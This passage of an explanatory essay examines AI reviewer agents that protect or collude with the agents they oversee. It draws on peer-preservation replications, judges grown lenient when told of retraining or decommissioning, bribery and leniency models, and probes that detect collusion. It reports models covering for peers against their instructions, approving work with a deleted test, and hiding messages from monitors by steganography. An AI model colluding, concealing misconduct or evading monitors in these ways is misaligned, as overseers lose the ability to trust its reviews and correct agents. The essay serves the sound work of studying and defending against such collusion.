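*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main experiments with five of the eight models. The models again gave cooperative peers more protection in most scenarios. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged software, so Google may have altered the model. The replication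 used about 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 points. It therefore provides good evidence that the effect exists but only a rough estimate of its size.

The replication also tested Kimi K3, a newer model, which still protected peers and usually wrote in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions. Among five sizes of Qwen 3.5, larger ones generally protected peers less. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. A company therefore can't assume that a newer reviewer, or one that reasons more, will be impartial, and it would have to test the one it uses.

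The most informative test replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the first explanation. This eases the concern that AIs are taking sides against people, but being lenient with everyone still makes a model a poor reviewer.

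### Mistakes, reluctance and bargains

A reviewer at the payment company might approve the refund agent's work for three different reasons. It may have missed the deleted test, it may have noticed but not wanted to cause the agent's shutdown, or it may expect the refund agent to approve the reviewer's work in return. The supervisor sees the same approval in each case.

Mistakes alone can make AI reviewers very lenient. *OSReward* (2026) examined AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failed work three times as often as they wrongly rejected good work, and even for the best judges the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to believe an agent that failed and then claimed success.

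A researcher can test for reluctance by keeping the work the same and changing what depends on the verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) did this with three AI judges of harmful replies. The judges became more lenient when told that a bad verdict would lead to a model's retraining or decommissioning. The effect was largest for incorrect replies, where the judges flagged about 17% fewer as unsafe, averaged over the comparisons that showed leniency. The same relative drop would reduce the share of misconduct an overseer detects from 60% to about 50%.

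But the judges also became more lenient when they learned that the verdict would decide whether a model was released to the public, although the researchers had expected them to become stricter. The judges may have been reluctant to hurt a model's chances of release, or mentioning any consequence may make them more lenient.

A bargain also requires the reviewed agent to have some benefit it can give back. The peers in the main experiments offered nothing and sent no messages, so peer-preservation is not evidence that the models had struck a deal. But the models protected cooperative peers more strongly, which suggests a habit of returning past favours, and agents could build bargains on that habit.

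| Reason for the lenient verdict | Does it depend on the consequences for the reviewed agent? | Does it depend on what the reviewed agent can give back? | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | No | No | Different evidence, different kinds of reviewer |
| Reluctance to do harm | Yes | No | Hide the consequences from the reviewer |
| Bargain | Yes | Yes | Reward reports, separate long-standing pairs |

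A company can run the same tests with planted misconduct, but it needs about 400 cases in each condition to reliably tell a 60% detection rate from a 50% one. Hiding the consequences from the reviewer is much easier. The company can ask the reviewer only whether the test is missing and let somebody else decide what happens to the agent, although a capable reviewer may still guess the consequences.

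### The price of a reviewer's silence

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published a model of bargains between supervisors and workers. In the model, a firm's owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide, and can pass it on to the owner or claim to have found nothing, but cannot forge it. The worker can secretly pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

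Suppose the worker would lose L if the supervisor reported, and that only a fraction k of anything the worker gives up reaches the supervisor, because secret payments are awkward. The worker can then offer at most kL. Honest reporting pays if the supervisor's reward for it, w, satisfies

w ≥ kL.

Suppose the refund agent would lose $1,000 worth of benefits if a reviewer reported the deleted test, and a fifth of any payment to the reviewer is lost in transfer. The reviewer can then receive at most $800. If the company pays only $500 for a report, the refund agent can give up $750, of which the reviewer receives $600. Compared with a report, this leaves the reviewer $100 better off and the refund agent $250 better off. If the company pays $800 or more, no deal can leave both better off.

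Gans and Holden recommend giving an agent credit for stopping when it cannot do the task. This reduces the incentive to cheat, but it does not make the bribe smaller once the agent has cheated. To shrink the bribe, the company would have to reduce what the agent loses when it is reported, for example by correcting the agent's work instead of replacing the agent.

More reviewers help here, provided they all have the proof and can each report alone. Suppose five reviewers know about the deletion and the company pays only the first to report. To keep them all quiet, the refund agent must now give each of them at least as much as the reward. It has $800, so a reward of just over $160 is enough to make this impossible. The advantage disappears if the refund agent can instead offer favours that take it little effort, such as approving all five reviewers' work.

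Unlike Tirole's supervisor, AI reviewers can report misconduct that never happened. A reward for every report would encourage false alarms, as Rosu and Wang found when they rewarded auditors for alarming findings. The company should reward only reports that someone has checked.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities get cartel members to report each other by punishing every member except the first to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of European truck makers that had coordinated prices for years. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

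For example, suppose two agents cover for each other. Each gains 10 if nobody finds out and loses 20 if somebody does, and the chance of being found out is 20%. If both stay silent, each can expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| An agent's choice | Value if its partner stays silent | Value if its partner confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
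| Stay silent | 4 | −20 |
| Confess, without leniency | −20 | −20 |
| Confess, with immunity for the first | 0 | −10 |
| Confess, with immunity and a reward of 5 for the first | 5 | −7.5 |

Without leniency, confessing never helps. With immunity, each agent should stay silent only if it is more than 71% sure that its partner will do the same. With the extra reward, confessing is better whatever the partner does. The cartel breaks even if the authorities have found nothing, because neither member can trust the other to stay silent.

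Copies of one model may escape this trap. If each copy expects the other to choose exactly as it does, it compares only the cases where both do the same thing. Staying silent together is worth 4, and confessing together is worth −7.5 even with the reward, so neither confesses. The company could waive the penalty for every agent that confesses and pay each of them more than 4, but it would lose much of the threat that keeps the necessary rewards small. Using reviewers from different developers seems a better solution, to the extent that they decide separately.

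Idowu and colleagues point out two other problems with leniency. Agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that has drifted into collusion through training may also not represent what it is doing as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess.

### Long partnerships and hidden messages

To induce a reviewer to report, a single reward must be worth more than all the future favours the reviewer would give up. Suppose a reviewer and the refund agent exchange favours worth $100 to each of them per job, and after each job there is a 90% chance that they will work together again. They can expect ten jobs in all, so the arrangement is worth $1,000 to the reviewer, more than the $800 reward for reporting. If the company reassigns agents often enough to cut that chance to 50%, they can expect only two jobs, and the arrangement is worth $200.

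Colluders also have to check that their partners keep the bargain and punish those who don't. Public price lists help human cartels do this, and a shared log might help agents do the same. Moving an agent to a new partner is less effective against collusion if the new partner can read in the log that the agent once reported a colleague, and refuses to cooperate with it.

Agents that cannot talk openly may still hide messages in ordinary text, which is called *steganography*. Researchers have shown that language models can do this, and that simple forms can emerge from badly designed training without anyone asking for them. Rewording the messages with another program does not always remove the hidden content. Agents can use these messages to make and monitor bargains that someone reading the log would not recognise.

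### What would count as a penalty for an AI

The $800 reward works only if the reviewer wants $800 or something else the company can give it. During training, a developer can change a model by raising or lowering its score. A deployed model usually no longer learns, so a fine is only a sentence in its prompt. The fines in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market had an effect because the prompts told the firms to maximise profit. A reviewer that protects a peer because it dislikes doing harm may not care about a bonus.

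Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI.

Sanctions could be lower scores in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, or exclusion from valuable work. In one simulation by Chica and colleagues, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. Those agents were learning from the penalty during the simulation. For a finished model, losing a tool limits the damage it can do, whether or not the loss deters it.

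When reviewers are copies of the same model, it is unclear whom to punish. Suspending one of five identical reviewers leaves four with the same tendencies, and a developer can change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. So the company should probably attach a bad record to both the base model and its developer, who is at least likely to care about losing a customer.

**Leniency and whistleblowing** could include a bounty for agents that report others, or agents dedicated to detecting collusion. To protect informers from retaliation, Banerjee proposes that the platform promise to compensate the first agent that leaves a price cartel if the others try to punish it. If the agents believe the promise, they all leave and the platform never has to pay. A platform can easily promise a pricing program more revenue, but it is less clear what would compensate a reviewer that other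 agents stop helping.

**Monitoring** depends less on the agents' motives, since a monitor can notice suspicious patterns even if no agent confesses. But copies of one model behave alike even without colluding. If all five reviewers approve the deleted test, they may have colluded or made the same mistake, and if it was a mistake, punishing them for collusion would teach them nothing useful. Idowu and colleagues suggest repeating an episode without letting the agents communicate. If the suspicious agreement continues, the agents probably did not need messages to produce it.

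**Market design** can make collusion harder to arrange. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they find out. Reviewers could likewise submit their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, and the company could hide which agent did the work. Hiding names prevents favours between particular agents, but the company would need a private register of agents' identities to sanction them. It also does little if a model can recognise its own writing style.

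**Governance** sets the rules for who oversees whom. The team that wants an agent to perform well should not set the threshold for flagging it. Public agencies rotate inspectors to keep them from getting too close to the firms they inspect, and a company can do the same with AI reviewers. But replacing a reviewer with a fresh copy of the same model removes only its memory. That would end a bargain that depends on memory, as it did in Cahyono's experiment once both agents had been wiped. A reluctance to flag other AIs that the model learned in training would remain, so the company would need a different model.

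### Detecting collusion from a model's internal activity

Colluding agents may write nothing suspicious in their messages, but their internal activity could still reveal the collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then combined the probe readings from all the agents in a group, for example by checking whether a few agents stood out from the rest.

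The method was tested on blackjack. In the colluding games, one agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code they had agreed on beforehand and hidden in ordinary table talk. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, reading the conversation for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, including the honest ones. Even when given examples of the committee collusion that the probes had learned from, a Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

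The best probe method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen colluding game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

That is an impressive result, particularly since the probes were not trained on card games. But if the readings for honest and colluding groups follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.99 means catching about 95% of collusion with a 5% false alarm rate. Most alarms would therefore still be false when collusion is rare, as they are with the auditors that read logs.

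The probes also worked less well, with only partial success, when Rose and colleagues tried them in environments where agents had started to collude without being told to. Better detection would be most valuable in these cases. In one such environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. No single way of combining the probes' readings worked best everywhere, and a company would not know in advance which to choose. Das and colleagues later found that the probes still ranked groups well when the agents knew about the monitoring, but that a fixed alarm threshold could miss far more colluding groups.

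In a suspected case of peer-preservation, a probe might help show whether the reviewer overlooked the deleted test or noticed it and kept quiet. The payment company could try this only with an open-weight model or one of its own, because it would need to read the model's internal activity. If it rents a reviewer whose developer keeps the weights private, the developer would have to run the probe.
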